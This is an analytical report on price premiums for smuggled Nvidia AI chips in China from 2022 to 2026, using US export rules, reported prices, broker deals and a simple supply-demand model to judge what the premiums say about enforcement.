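# Price premiums on smuggled Nvidia chips as a measure of export enforcement

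## What a smuggling premium measures

Nvidia, an American company, designs the chips that companies use to train and run most large AI models. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones to China, because advanced AI can have military uses. Traders still get some into China through a gray market, diverting chips from lawful buyers abroad and reselling them, usually in servers that hold eight chips each. Chinese buyers pay more for these servers than lawful buyers in the United States do. The smuggling premium is the difference as a percentage of the US price, so a server that sells for twice the US price has a premium of 100%.

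In late November 2026, sellers in China were asking up to $3.4 million for a server of B300s, one of Nvidia's most advanced chips. *Export-banned Nvidia Blackwell B300 servers are openly for sale in China* (Ferreira, 2026) put that at five to six times the US price, a premium of 400% to 500%. Such a price is consistent with two opposing views of the export controls. Some people take it as proof that the controls work, since nobody would pay six times the US price for something easy to get, while others take it as proof that they fail, since the server is for sale at all. Ferreira attributes the continued supply partly to uneven enforcement.

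### The chips and the rules

Six chips recur in the price reports. The A100 dates from 2020 and its successor, the H100, from 2022. The H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory. The H20 is a slower chip in the same family, which Nvidia designed to fall under the US limits so that it could be sold legally in China. The B200 and B300 belong to the next generation, Blackwell, and the B300 is the newest of the six.

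The US rules have changed often:

- **October 2022.** The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that runs export controls, restricts the A100 and H100. Nvidia offers scaled-down versions to Chinese customers.
- **October 2023.** BIS tightens the limits to catch those versions. Nvidia follows with the H20.
- **January 2025.** BIS issues the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. In May 2025 it announces that it will not enforce the rule.
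- **April 2025.** Washington requires a license for the H20 as well, then relents in the summer.
- **January 2026.** BIS begins to consider licenses for the H200 case by case, with the US government taking 25% of sales. Blackwell chips stay off limits.
- **November 2026.** A new rule covers remote access, meaning the rental of computing time on chips that stay in another country.

BIS (2026) released the last of these on November 15, and it took effect four days later. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the rule requires a license to supply chips to data centers that provide large amounts of computing to Chinese-headquartered companies. It also extends the license requirement for the chips themselves to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but exempts qualifying US-headquartered buyers. Permission to sell the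 H200 to China has mattered less than it might have, because US conditions complicated the approvals and Beijing was reportedly hesitant to buy (China Money Network, *China’s AI Ambitions Test US Curbs on Nvidia Chips*, 2026).

The export controls are American rules, and reselling a restricted chip inside China does not break Chinese law. International trade lawyers quoted in *Underground Network* (2024) said that many other jurisdictions do not generally treat sales of these chips to China as a crime either. *THE NVIDIA AI GPU BLACK MARKET* (2025), an investigation by the hardware-review outlet GamersNexus based on interviews with middlemen, users and repair shops, describes the Chinese end of the trade as "just a market". *China’s military and government buy Nvidia chips despite US ban* (2024), a Reuters review of tender documents published in The Star, found that military bodies, state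 research institutes and universities had bought small batches.

*倒卖B300* ("Reselling the B300"), an October 2026 report in the Chinese business magazine Caijing, warns that people who help bring a smuggled server into China risk prosecution there as accomplices to smuggling, and that courts may not protect a contract for goods of unlawful origin. Still, a dealer in Shenzhen can quote a price to a stranger more openly than a heroin dealer can, which is why so many prices are available.

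### What the buyer pays for

The Chinese price of a server breaks down as follows:

price in China = reference price + import tax + diversion cost + scarcity rent

The reference price is what a lawful buyer, usually in the United States, pays for the same hardware on the same date. Import tax is mainly value added tax (VAT), which is 13% on ordinary imports. Diversion cost covers freight, middlemen, concealment and what participants charge for risking arrest or seizure. Freight is a small part of it for a machine worth half a million dollars. Scarcity rent is the remainder, which sellers keep because buyers want more servers than are available.

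A contract that Caijing saw shows how far this breakdown can go in practice. On September 8, 2026 a seller offered a B300 server in Shenzhen for 10.3 million yuan, tax included, with delivery in four to eight weeks. The same article gives the US factory price as about $550,000 and converts currency at about 6.7 yuan to the dollar. At that rate the contract price was $1.54 million and the premium 180%. VAT made up about $177,000 of the price, or 32 percentage points of the premium. The other 148 points, roughly $810,000, were diversion cost and scarcity rent, in proportions that the contract does not reveal. (A company that can deduct the tax from the VAT it owes on its own sales does not really bear it, so for such a buyer the premium was closer to 150%.)

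Tax can also look like a price rise. In early August, an employee of a chip services firm told Caijing that a B300 for later delivery cost $1.35 million, or 9.06 million yuan. The magazine later reported a price of 10.3 million yuan and described this as an increase of a million yuan in a month. Caijing does not specify whether the August figure included tax. If it did not, adding 13% VAT brings it to 10.24 million yuan, which accounts for nearly the whole increase.

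The distinction between diversion cost and scarcity rent is the one that matters for judging enforcement, and the hardest to make. Suppose a trader received $800,000 for moving a server. If the trader would have done it for $100,000, most of the payment was rent, but if nobody would have done it for less than $800,000, all of it was cost. The buyer pays the same amount in both cases, so evidence on the split has to come from elsewhere, mainly from court cases that reveal what smugglers paid each other.

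### Why the same premium can have different causes

In a simple model with invented numbers, a server costs $500,000 in the United States, there is no tax, and traders divert 1,000 servers a month to China. The easiest server to divert costs an extra $50,000, and each additional one costs $200 more than the last, as traders turn to less willing suppliers. The thousandth therefore costs about $250,000 to divert, and the Chinese price settles at about $750,000, a premium of 50%. Each $500 increase in the Chinese price reduces monthly sales by one server.

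If inspections and prosecutions add $350,000 to the cost of diverting each server, traders cannot pass on the full increase, because some buyers drop out. The price rises to $1 million, the premium reaches 100%, and sales fall to 500 servers a month.

From the same starting point, the premium can also reach 100% if enforcement doesn't change but Chinese demand grows until buyers would take 2,250 servers a month at $1 million each. Traders can supply that many because the higher price covers the cost of more expensive sources. In this case, though, sales more than double.

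In another case, the authorities close off a large source without raising anyone's costs. Only 500 servers get through, and buyers bid the price up to $1 million each.

| Case | Price in China | Premium | Servers a month | Scarcity rent a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $750,000 | 50% | 1,000 | $100 million |
| Diversion costs $350,000 more per server | $1,000,000 | 100% | 500 | $25 million |
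| Chinese demand grows | $1,000,000 | 100% | 2,250 | $506 million |
| Authorities hold the number to 500 | $1,000,000 | 100% | 500 | $200 million |

Price alone does not distinguish the last three rows, but the number of servers separates growing demand from tighter supply. The rent column shows that smugglers' profits can rise even when enforcement works, contrary to the common argument that large profits mean it has failed. When the authorities halve the number of servers without raising costs, the remaining traders earn twice as much as before.

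Losing a substitute has the same effect as growing demand. Chinese companies that cannot buy a B300 can rent one abroad, buy a less powerful Nvidia chip legally or use a Chinese chip, and when one of those options disappears, its users turn to the gray market. Downing (2026), in *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, linked a price of $2.8 million in early November to shortages of both overseas rentals and export-compliant cards. Restricting rentals can therefore raise the smuggling premium without making smuggling any harder, and in the model it would also raise the number of smuggled chips.

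Even a fall in volume would show only that supply had tightened, which can happen without stricter enforcement. Nvidia's products are in short supply everywhere. In mid-November 2026 Colette Kress, then the company's interim chief executive, said that demand far exceeded supply. Chinese policy can also tighten supply. James (2026), in *China black market Nvidia prices rocket in wake of smuggling crackdown*, reported that servers built on the five-year-old A100 had tripled in price after a crackdown on smuggling and a customs freeze, so the increase reflects both.

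Even so, volume is the most useful thing to know, but estimates of it are poor. The best-known comes from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Its *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) uses a simulation that extrapolates from known cases, and estimates that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled to China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. In the model above, the volumes under tighter enforcement and stronger demand differ by a factor of four and a half. The CNAS range spans a factor of twenty or more, which is too wide to tell the two apart. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit that traces illicit networks, searched six months of government records and concluded that its count "almost certainly" understated the true volume. Nvidia calls smuggling "a drop in the bucket", according to Tom's Hardware's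 *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*.

An analyst interpreting a premium may need to know whether the supply of smuggled chips is growing or shrinking more than how large it is. CNAS found 132 listings for restricted chips on three Chinese online marketplaces. Its researchers thought the stock figures in the listings were unreliable, but repeating the search every quarter might still show how supply was changing.

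### Three readings of the premium

**A high premium shows that enforcement works.** On this view, enforcement can work without stopping every chip. CNAS's *Preventing AI Chip Smuggling to China* (2023) argued that even if Chinese labs could still get enough smuggled chips for large training runs, efforts against smuggling would make those runs more expensive and raise what China must spend to keep pace. A lab with $100 million can buy about 180 B300 servers at $550,000 each but only 29 at $3.4 million, and it can't spend the money that goes to the premium on engineers or electricity.

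The value of raising the cost of diversion depends on how buyers respond to price. In the model, they drop out fairly readily as the price rises. Caijing describes buyers in 2026 as desperate for servers at any cost. If that is accurate, a rise in diversion cost passes almost entirely into the price and hardly reduces the number of chips smuggled. China then pays more for nearly the same computing power, which is a real cost but a smaller achievement than the 2023 paper's goal of holding smuggling to tens or hundreds of chips a year.

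**A low premium shows that the supply route is open.** If restricted chips sell for little more than they do in the United States, moving them cannot be very costly or risky. The evidence for this view comes mostly from 2024. Semafor's *China’s underground AI chip market* described more than 70 distributors who advertised openly and could usually deliver within weeks. GZERO Media's *When banned US chips are cheaper in China* cited a Financial Times finding that high-end Nvidia chips were cheaper to access through Chinese data centers than in the United States. Live in the Future's *The U.S. Charged a Supermicro Co-Founder With Smuggling $2.5 Billion*, an essay from 2026, makes the argument most fully. It compares a premium of about 50% on H100 servers with the much larger markups on illegal drugs and concludes that many suppliers must be competing. It argues that the premium would be 100%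 to 200% or more if enforcement were severely limiting supply.

A low premium does put a ceiling on the cost of diversion. If a server sells for $150,000 above the US price, diverting it cost at most $150,000, unless the trader lost money. But a low premium doesn't show that many chips are getting through, because weak demand would also keep it low. Nor does a high premium mean that chips are hard to get. The B300 premium of late 2026 is at least twice the level that the essay treats as a sign of choked supply, yet Ferreira found that buying a B300 in Shenzhen only required asking the right person. The essay acknowledges that its price data date from mid-2024. It also includes the best objection to its own thesis, that the controls only need to prevent smuggling on the scale that the largest training runs require.

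**The premium mostly reflects demand, and it rewards smugglers.** In June 2026 the Financial Times reported that the price of a B300 server had more than doubled in six months from 4 million yuan, and attributed the rise to strong Chinese demand that persisted despite the American crackdown. TechNews carried the findings in *美管制難擋中企強勁需求，輝達 AI 晶片黑市價翻倍* (2026). A year earlier, analysts cited by DIGITIMES said high margins and strong demand were keeping the trade alive. On this view, a rising premium makes enforcement harder because it funds further smuggling. CNAS calculated in 2025 that smugglers had probably made about $140 million from three reported cases, compared with an annual BIS enforcement budget of $55 million. Caijing found former restaurant owners, gold dealers, bitcoin miners and beauty-salon owners trying to broker B300s.

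But demand only explains why buyers will pay so much, not why more sellers cannot supply them. If anyone could bring in servers, newcomers would do so until the price fell back to the cost of diversion. Large rents that last for months require a bottleneck, and the would-be brokers in Caijing's report faced one, since they had no servers to sell. The possible causes are enforcement, Nvidia's limited output and Chinese customs. A demand-driven premium is therefore compatible with effective enforcement, and both may well have been present in 2026.

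### Problems with the price data

Most published prices are what sellers quoted to reporters or prospective buyers. Prices from completed sales are much rarer. According to The Decoder's *Banned Nvidia AI chips worth over $100 million shipped to China*, one trader showed the New York Times evidence of a shipment of more than 2,000 advanced chips for $103 million in April 2024. CNAS cites a $120 million order for servers holding 2,400 H100s, which is $50,000 a chip, or $400,000 for an eight-GPU server. That is close to the quote of about $420,000 in the Live in the Future essay, so the asking prices for 2024 look about right.

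There is more reason to doubt the 2026 prices. One professional reseller in Caijing's report spent two months looking for B300s in Shenzhen and did not complete a deal. The closest he came was a seller who would sell him one server only if he also signed for eight more to be delivered later. Many of the quoted prices came from middlemen who had no stock, so those quotes are weak evidence.

Delivery terms matter almost as much. In September 2026, a B300 server in Shenzhen cost over 15 million yuan for immediate delivery and 10.3 million under a contract for later delivery. Measured against the same $550,000, the premium was above 300% for immediate delivery and 180% for later delivery. Part of the gap reflects the risk that the seller will break the contract. Caijing describes a trader who agrees to sell a server for 7 million yuan, but by the time it arrives, the spot price has passed 13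 million. Even after paying a 30% penalty for breach of contract, the trader makes almost 4 million yuan more by selling to someone else.

The reference price also varies. Reports use Nvidia's list price, a factory price or an unspecified "US price", and for the H100 server the list price alone ranged from $280,000 to $300,000, enough to turn a 50% premium into a 40% one. Policy can also shift the reference price. *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* (Stan, 2026) reports that after the November 2026 rule, sellers outside China offered thousands of B300s meant for data centers that would have served Chinese customers, and rental prices there dipped. If such sales lowered the lawful price from $550,000 to $500,000, the premium at a Chinese price of $2.75 million would rise from 400% to 450% without any change inside China.

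A price in yuan has to be converted at the exchange rate of its own date, which articles that repeat old quotes often fail to do. The 2024 H100 quote of 3 million yuan comes to $414,000 at the mid-2024 rate of about 7.25 yuan to the dollar, a 48% premium over the list price of $280,000. Converting it at the autumn 2026 rate of 6.7 gives $448,000 and overstates the premium as 60%.

The A100 servers in James's report sold for up to $82,000 in June 2026. Because they were used, the premium should be calculated from the second-hand price of a five-year-old A100 server in the United States that month. Nvidia launched its own eight-GPU A100 server at $199,000 in 2020. Compared with that price, the Chinese buyers would seem to be getting a discount of nearly 60%, even though the price of the servers had just tripled.

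## A100 and H100 prices in China, 2022 to 2024

In September 2022, shortly before the broader October rules, the US government ordered Nvidia to stop exporting the A100 and H100 to China. The first detailed prices date from June 2023. For the Reuters article *Inside China's underground market for high-end Nvidia AI chips*, Ye, Kirton and Lin (2023) interviewed ten vendors in Hong Kong and mainland China. Two vendors in Huaqiangbei, the electronics district of Shenzhen, asked $20,000 for an A100, about double the usual price, or a premium of about 100%. The co-founder of a Hong Kong startup received quotes of HK$150,000 ($19,150) per card, without a warranty.

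The vendors sold chips in small numbers. They bought surplus stock from Nvidia's large shipments to American companies, or imported through firms registered in places such as India, Taiwan and Singapore. Their customers were mostly app developers, startups, researchers and gamers. Only one of the ten vendors could get H100s. The research firm TrendForce estimated that a model like OpenAI's GPT would need more than 30,000 A100s, far more than these vendors could supply. Big Chinese technology companies had less need of these vendors because they could still buy Nvidia's scaled-down versions, the A800 and H800.

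### How much of the 2023 premium was shortage

ChatGPT had set off a worldwide rush for Nvidia chips. At the worst point, customers waited 8 to 11 months for an H100, according to TrendForce's *NVIDIA's H100 AI Chip No Longer Out of Reach* (2024). List prices understate what a chip is worth in such a market, since buyers who pay them also have to wait. Some of the $10,000 markup in Shenzhen was probably a charge for immediate delivery, which an American buyer in a hurry might have paid too.

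Chips that could be exported legally provide better evidence. An early 2025 digest of two Chinese articles in the newsletter ChinaTalk relays an August 2023 account from a strategic planner at a leading Chinese technology company. The planner said the company had bought A100s, A800s, H100s and H800s that year from small distributors with stray stock, at 1.5 to 2 times Nvidia's official prices. Nvidia could legally export the A800 and H800 to China until that October. If buyers paid 50% to 100% over list price for legal chips, the risk of smuggling cannot account for most of the premium on banned ones. The planner gave a single range for all four chips, though, so the banned ones may have been at the top of it. The export controls also raised demand for the legal chips by removing better ones from sale.

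Charlie Chai, an analyst in Shanghai, told Reuters in June 2023 that the premiums could collapse once the many Chinese AI startups buying the chips dropped out of the market. Prices rose at first, but his prediction turned out to be roughly right.

### The October 2023 rules and the fall in prices

When the October 2023 rules restricted the A800 and H800, which had been legal substitutes for banned chips, Nvidia canceled many Chinese orders. Customers who wanted the H20 or Nvidia's other replacements had to order again and wait several months. Many Chinese internet and AI companies had avoided smuggled chips for fear of damaging their relations with Nvidia. Some of them now bought banned chips instead of waiting, according to three brokers and procurement documents cited in *Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling to China Becomes an Industry* (Liu, 2024).

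The price of a server with eight H100s from the American company Supermicro peaked at 3.2 million yuan after the October rules, then fell to 2.5 million by September 2024, according to a Chinese data-center vendor cited in the Financial Times article *Nvidia's AI Chips Are Cheaper In China Than the US* (McMorrow and Olcott, 2024). *Rumored Sharp Drop in H100 Server Black Market Prices in China* (TrendForce, 2024) relays a Taiwanese newspaper's report from the middle of that decline, when servers that had cost over 3 million yuan were selling for 2.7 to 2.8 million.

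The table compares these prices with the official price of $280,000 to $300,000. It converts yuan at 7.25 to the dollar, except for the September 2024 prices, which it converts at the rate of 7.14 implied by the Financial Times article.

| Date | Price of an H100 server | In dollars | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Peak after October 2023 | 3.2 million yuan | $441,000 | 47–58% |
| Before the April 2024 fall | 3 million yuan | $414,000 | 38–48% |
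| April 2024, mainland | 2.7–2.8 million yuan | $372,000–386,000 | 24–38% |
| April 2024, Hong Kong | 2.6 million yuan | $359,000 | 20–28% |
| September 2024 | 2.5 million yuan | $350,000 | 17–25% |

US restrictions cover Hong Kong as well as the mainland, so a server in the Hong Kong row had already been diverted and only had to be moved across the border. The difference between the Hong Kong and mainland prices, 100,000 to 200,000 yuan (about $14,000 to $28,000), had to cover the cost of that move. This is less than the 13% Chinese VAT, which comes to 338,000 yuan on a server priced at 2.6 million, so probably either the mainland prices excluded the tax or the traders hadn't paid it.

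TrendForce also reports that when servers sold for over 3 million yuan, some middlemen made more than 10% after freight and tariffs. That is around $40,000 on a server whose total markup was $114,000 to $134,000. The rest went to freight, tariffs and other people in the chain.

### Why prices fell

Nvidia's supply had improved everywhere. By February 2024 the wait for an H100 was down to three or four months, and some companies that had bought large quantities were reselling them. *Nvidia H100 GPU black market prices drop in China*, from Tom's Hardware, adds that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that manufactures Nvidia's chips, had more capacity for the packaging step that joins processor and memory. Shorter waits made immediate delivery less valuable, and resales gave brokers more places to buy. Improved supply is the best-supported explanation for the April drop in prices, since the shorter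 waits came first and weren't confined to China.

The press reports attribute the April fall more to the H200, which Nvidia was about to launch. Traders who had hoarded H100s reportedly sold them off before the new chip made them less desirable. That would explain why prices fell so suddenly. It would also mean that prices peaked in the winter partly because traders were holding back stock, which had little to do with American enforcement. But hoarders could sell their stock only once, and prices were even lower in September, so something else must have kept them down.

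Chinese demand is one possible explanation. H20s arrived during 2024, and Caijing estimated that China put about 700,000 into operation that year. Meanwhile, many companies that had rushed to train large models in 2023 gave up. Sellers told the Wall Street Journal for *Underground Network* that panic buying had eased and supply had become steadier.

Much of that steadier supply came from larger smuggling operations. Gregory Allen, who directs a center on AI at a Washington think tank, wrote in testimony to the House science committee that there was no public evidence of large-scale Nvidia chip smuggling before October 2023. Industry sources told him that large H100 operations were under way by early 2024. A broker's warehouse in Hong Kong held 600 servers with 4,800 H100s when Liu visited in May 2024. That is more than CNAS (2023)'s best guess for all controlled AI chips reaching China in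 2023, which was in the hundreds and plausibly the low thousands.

### The market surveys of summer 2024

Two newspaper investigations describe the market after prices fell. The Wall Street Journal contacted 25 of the more than 70 distributors it found advertising. Many could supply dozens of high-end chips a month, and some promised larger preorders within one to two weeks. In August, Swanson and Fu's New York Times article *With smugglers and front companies, China is skirting US AI bans* reported that one Shenzhen vendor offered delivery in two weeks and another took orders for 200 or 300 chips at a time. A year earlier, nine of the ten vendors Reuters interviewed did not offer H100s.

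Sellers in the Journal's report typically asked $22,500 for an A100 and $32,400 for an H100, compared with usual prices of about $10,000 and $25,000. The premiums were 125% and 30%. Both chips are small and go through the same channels, so the A100 should not have cost more to smuggle. If a markup of $7,400 on an H100 covered sellers' costs, then at least $5,100 of the $12,500 markup on an A100 had a cause other than smuggling. The cause may have been scarcity of the older model, or an error in the reference price, because the A100 comes with either 40 or 80 gigabytes of memory, at different prices, and the Journal does not specify which one the sellers had.

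These sellers also said that prices had more than halved since the summer of 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Reuters's report that vendors were asking $20,000 for an A100 in June 2023, which is less than the Journal's $22,500. Prices might have spiked later that summer, or the sellers might have been thinking mainly of H100s. The fall in server prices, about a fifth from their peak, is better documented.

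Couriers got very little of the markup. A student who carried six chips home to China from Singapore in the fall of 2023 earned $100 for each.

### Prices in actual deals

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026), a study of how much computing power smugglers have moved to China, gives the prices of three large broker deals from 2024. The first is the $103 million shipment that a trader described to the New York Times. Epoch AI puts the original value of the hardware, about 2,000 chips, at about $50 million, which would make the premium 106%.

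That premium is almost certainly too high. Fifty million dollars for 2,000 chips is $25,000 each, the usual price of an H100 without a server, but the New York Times described a shipment of complete servers. Two thousand chips fill 250 servers, so the price was about $412,000 per server, or 37% to 47% above the official server price.

| Deal | Servers | Price per server | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
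| Trader in Shenzhen, $103 million | about 250 | $412,000 | 37–47% |
| Broker in Malaysia, $120 million | 300 | $400,000 | 33–43% |
| Broker in Hong Kong, $230 million | 600 | $383,000 | 28–37% |

The Hong Kong deal is the most informative because Liu gives both the hardware's value and its sale price. The hardware was worth about $180 million, or $300,000 per server, so the premium was 28%. The markup of $83,000 per server had to cover shell companies, transport, concealment and the broker's profit, so it is an upper limit on what diversion cost the broker.

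Measured this way, the prices in the three deals are within 8% of each other. Quotes for single H100 cards varied much more. In September 2024 the Financial Times found them at $23,000 to $30,000 in Shenzhen's electronics market and $31,000 to $33,000 online. At 7.25 yuan to the dollar, buyers in the three deals paid 2.8 to 3 million yuan per server. This matched or slightly exceeded the April asking prices, perhaps because the parties had agreed on some of the prices before prices fell.

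None of these figures comes from audited accounts. The trader in the first deal showed reporters photographs and a message to his own supplier, so the final customer may have paid more than $103 million. Tax invoices are stronger evidence, but the ones that have surfaced are from 2025 and record a sale within one corporate group. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese Nvidia Cloud Partner procured 300 servers with banned AI GPUs* reports that these invoices cover 308 servers, most of them models built for the H100 or H200, at an average of $299,000 each.

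### A falling reference price

The premium may have fallen less after April 2024 than it appears. Dylan Patel of the research firm SemiAnalysis told the Financial Times that Nvidia had recently cut its prices and was charging $20,000 to $23,000 for an H100. A court case supports his figures. According to The Wire China, a Texas businessman bought 60 H100 baseboards, circuit boards that hold eight chips each, from Lenovo in October 2024 for $10.8 million, or $22,500 per chip. He lied about where they would go, but he paid the price of an ordinary American sale.

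If the chip price fell from $25,000 to about $21,500, an eight-chip server should have become $28,000 cheaper, and the official range would drop to between $252,000 and $272,000. The September price of $350,000 would then include a premium of 29% to 39%, no lower than in April. The evidence for the earlier fall in the premium, from the peak to April, is more reliable because the reports use the same official price for both dates.

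### Why rents were lower in China

McMorrow and Olcott also found that four small Chinese cloud companies charged about $6 an hour for a server with eight A100s, while small American ones charged about $10. They took the lower Chinese price as a sign that smuggled chips were plentiful.

Only the small companies offered the discount. Alibaba and ByteDance charged two to four times as much, comparable to the $15 to $32 that Amazon's cloud service charged. A startup founder said the big companies had to think about compliance and did not want smuggled chips.

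The head of a small Chinese cloud company offered another explanation: "Engineers are cheap, power is cheap, and competition is fierce." Cheap power can't have mattered much. Nvidia rates its own eight-A100 server at a maximum of 6.5 kilowatts, which before cooling costs 65 cents an hour at 10 cents a kilowatt-hour. Even free electricity would explain only about a sixth of the $4 gap.

Competition explains more, because much of China's computing power was idle. ChinaTalk cites an estimate by the Chinese outlet TMTPost that customers used about a third of the capacity of China's AI computing centers in the first half of 2024, or 560 million of 1.7 billion available chip-hours. Local governments and companies new to the business had bought chips because they assumed owning them would be profitable, then put them in scattered data centers that they did not know how to run. Some industry experts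 expected the excess capacity to last until mid-2025.

A company that already owns a server will rent it out for anything above its running costs, but a trader bringing in another has to recover the full price. A server rented at $6 an hour earns about $53,000 a year if it is never idle. At that rate, eight A100s bought at the 2023 price of $20,000 each would take three years to pay for themselves, before any other expense, and nine years if customers rented them a third of the time. Nobody would knowingly have bought smuggled A100s on those terms, so the cheap servers more likely belonged to owners who had misjudged the market or had bought their chips before September 2022, when Nvidia could still export the A100 to China. H100 rents would have been a better test of smuggling, since Nvidia never sold that chip in China.

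Some buyers kept paying a premium for H100 servers despite this spare capacity, partly because much of it was little use for training a large model. Companies that advertised clusters of 10,000 chips sometimes had them spread over several sites, so the chips could not be used together to train one model. State-backed customers also bought smuggled chips to build regional data centers, which kept server prices up and added to the glut of computing time.

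### Tighter rules and a lower premium

The October 2023 rules banned more chips but did little to make diversion riskier. CNAS noted in 2025 that smuggling American technology to China had rarely led to criminal or civil penalties. The $120 million order in Malaysia was large enough that Nvidia had to inspect it on site, but the servers passed and left for China shortly afterward. Since the number of smuggled chips grew while the premium fell, supply must have expanded faster than demand. Enforcement may even have become somewhat stricter in these months, but not enough to stop supply from outpacing demand. The Hong Kong broker could still fill his warehouse at a markup of $83,000 on a $300,000 server, so he cannot have been under severe pressure.

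The startup founder believed that Alibaba and ByteDance largely kept away from smuggled chips. If so, the controls lowered the premium by keeping what would have been the richest customers out of the gray market. They did not keep every large company out entirely, since Liu found purchases made in the names of employees at some of China's largest technology companies. Still, a 30% premium in a market that the biggest buyers mostly avoid is compatible with a real loss of computing power for them, which the price of a server in Shenzhen does not measure.

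## Blackwell servers in China, 2025

At the start of 2025, Chinese companies could still legally buy one strong Nvidia chip, the H20. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which counts China's AI chips by source, estimates that Chinese buyers had bought about 1.5 million H20s by April. That month the US government began requiring a license to export them, which stopped sales. Over the next three months, traders sold at least $1 billion worth of smuggled Nvidia chips in China.

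### The loss of the H20

The H20 calculates at about 15% of the H200's speed, so it is a poor chip for training large models. But Nvidia gave it unusually fast memory, which matters more for inference, the work of running a model after training. ChinaTalk considers it arguably better than the H100 for inference. Biden administration officials considered restricting the H20 but decided against it. One of their estimates was that losing it would make inference three to six times more expensive for Chinese companies (Advisor Perspectives, 2025).

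Chinese chips could not fill the gap. GMT Eight's *H20 Resumes Sales in China* (2025) quotes a product manager for servers with Chinese processors, who said that manufacturers had limited capacity and were concentrating on large clients, leaving little for smaller businesses. Those businesses could wait, rent computing time abroad or turn to the gray market, where Nvidia's new B200 was on sale.

For training, a smuggled B200 server was much better value than an H20 server. The B200 does about 17 times as many calculations per second as the H20, by ChinaTalk's figures, but in July 2025 a smuggled B200 server cost less than three times as much. TrendForce's *NVIDIA H20 Sales Restart Sparks Buzz* (2025) gives a distributor's H20 price of 1.25 million yuan, compared with 3 to 3.5 million for the B200. The comparison was closer for inference because the H20 has fast memory.

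The H20 server cost almost the same in July as in early March, before the rule, but the rule may still have caused a shortage. Buyers had already pushed prices up in February and March. The July quote also dates from the day Nvidia announced that sales would resume, so it is a poor guide to prices in May or June.

The H20 rule's effect on smuggling is hard to isolate because the B200 arrived at about the same time. Nvidia began shipping B200s to other countries in larger quantities in 2025, according to BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025). Even without the rule, the gray market would have had a much better product to sell. Large companies such as ByteDance and Tencent, which applied to buy H20s once sales were due to resume, also had strong reasons to avoid smuggled hardware. Most B200 buyers were independent data-center operators, smaller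 companies and firms on US blacklists, according to Notebookcheck's *Billion-dollar Nvidia B200 shipments bypass US export curbs to China*.

Even so, the rule probably pushed some buyers into the gray market. Demand for B200s jumped after the H20 ban and eased when the US government agreed to let H20 sales resume, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese companies allegedly smuggled in $1bn worth of Nvidia AI chips*. The B200's arrival alone would not explain why demand responded to news about the H20.

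### The Financial Times investigation

The $1 billion estimate comes from a Financial Times investigation published on July 24, 2025. Its reporters used company filings, interviews with people directly involved in the deals, and sales contracts, which do not prove that the chips were delivered. Several Chinese distributors began selling B200s in May to companies that supply data centers for Chinese AI firms, according to Export Compliance Daily's *$1 Billion of Advanced Nvidia Chips Smuggled to China Earlier This Year* (2025).

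Epoch AI estimates that the $1 billion represents about 24,000 chips, assuming 55% were B200s, with the combined computing power of about 44,000 H100s. Over roughly 14 months, China had imported almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equal in computing power to about 220,000 H100s. By this measure, the smuggled chips nearly replaced an average three months' supply of H20s and cost about a quarter as much. They replaced less of the H20s' capacity for inference, which also depends on memory speed.

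The largest seller that the Financial Times identified was Gate of the Era, a company in Anhui province. Founded in February, it obtained at least two bulk shipments of B200 servers and sold nearly $400 million worth, directly and through other traders. That is about 880 servers at July prices. Other sellers advertised on the social media apps Douyin and Xiaohongshu and let buyers test a server before collecting it. Some distributors also advertised the B300, which was not yet on sale.

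A B200 server cost more than 4 million yuan (about $560,000) in mid-May. The price then fell to 3–3.5 million yuan ($420,000–$490,000), which the Financial Times put at about 50% above the US price. Traders also quoted Reuters more than 3 million yuan that month, according to Pakistan Today's *China's underground Nvidia chip repair industry booms amid US export bans*.

A 50% premium implies a US price of $280,000 to $327,000. Import figures for Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company, suggest this is about right. Epoch AI cites reporting that Megaspeed imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, containing at least 136,000 chips. That is about $270,000 for every eight chips, and some were probably older and cheaper than the B200. Measured against the same US price, the premium in mid-May was at least 70% and perhaps 100%.

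At a US price of $300,000, the July markup was about $150,000 per server. If the Chinese price included 13% VAT, roughly $100,000 remained for diversion costs and profit. The Hong Kong broker's markup in 2024 was $83,000, before the cost of moving the servers to the mainland. The markup had therefore risen only modestly, despite the newer chip and the loss of the H20.

Buyers also gave up Nvidia's technical support, but replacing it was fairly cheap. One repair company charged 10,000 to 20,000 yuan per chip, according to BNN Bloomberg. At those prices, repairing all eight chips in a server once would have cost at most $22,000.

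### Why the price fell

The fall in price could mean that traders were bringing in more servers or that buyers wanted fewer. On July 15, Nvidia announced that it was applying to sell the H20 again and that the US government had assured it of licenses. Resellers noticed a dip in B200 sales as customers considered buying the H20 legally, so weaker demand probably explains some of the drop in prices in late July.

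The announcement is less likely to explain the whole fall since May. The Financial Times published its findings only nine days after it, and Notebookcheck reports that prices fluctuated between 3 and 3.5 million yuan. This suggests that prices had been in that range for some time, though none of the accounts gives a precise date for the fall.

The H20's return also amounted to very little. By late August, the US government had granted licenses to some Chinese customers, but Nvidia had not shipped any chips under them, according to NVIDIA's *Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2025). Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported that the Chinese authorities were also discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. There is no sign that the premium recovered in the autumn, as it should have if the prospect of H20s had been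 holding it down. B300 servers cost about 4 million yuan at the end of the year, probably no more than 15% above the US price. Epoch AI considers it unclear whether gray-market sales rebounded.

Growing supply therefore better explains most of the fall. In May the B200 was new and scarce, and buyers paid part of the premium to get one early. As Nvidia shipped more B200s worldwide, traders had more servers to divert.

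Supply also appears to have been elastic, meaning that traders could bring in many more servers without a large rise in price. They sold about $1 billion of chips in three months, just as a legal substitute disappeared, and the premium still fell to about 50%. One of the largest sellers was only a few months old, which suggests that newcomers with access to stock faced few other obstacles.

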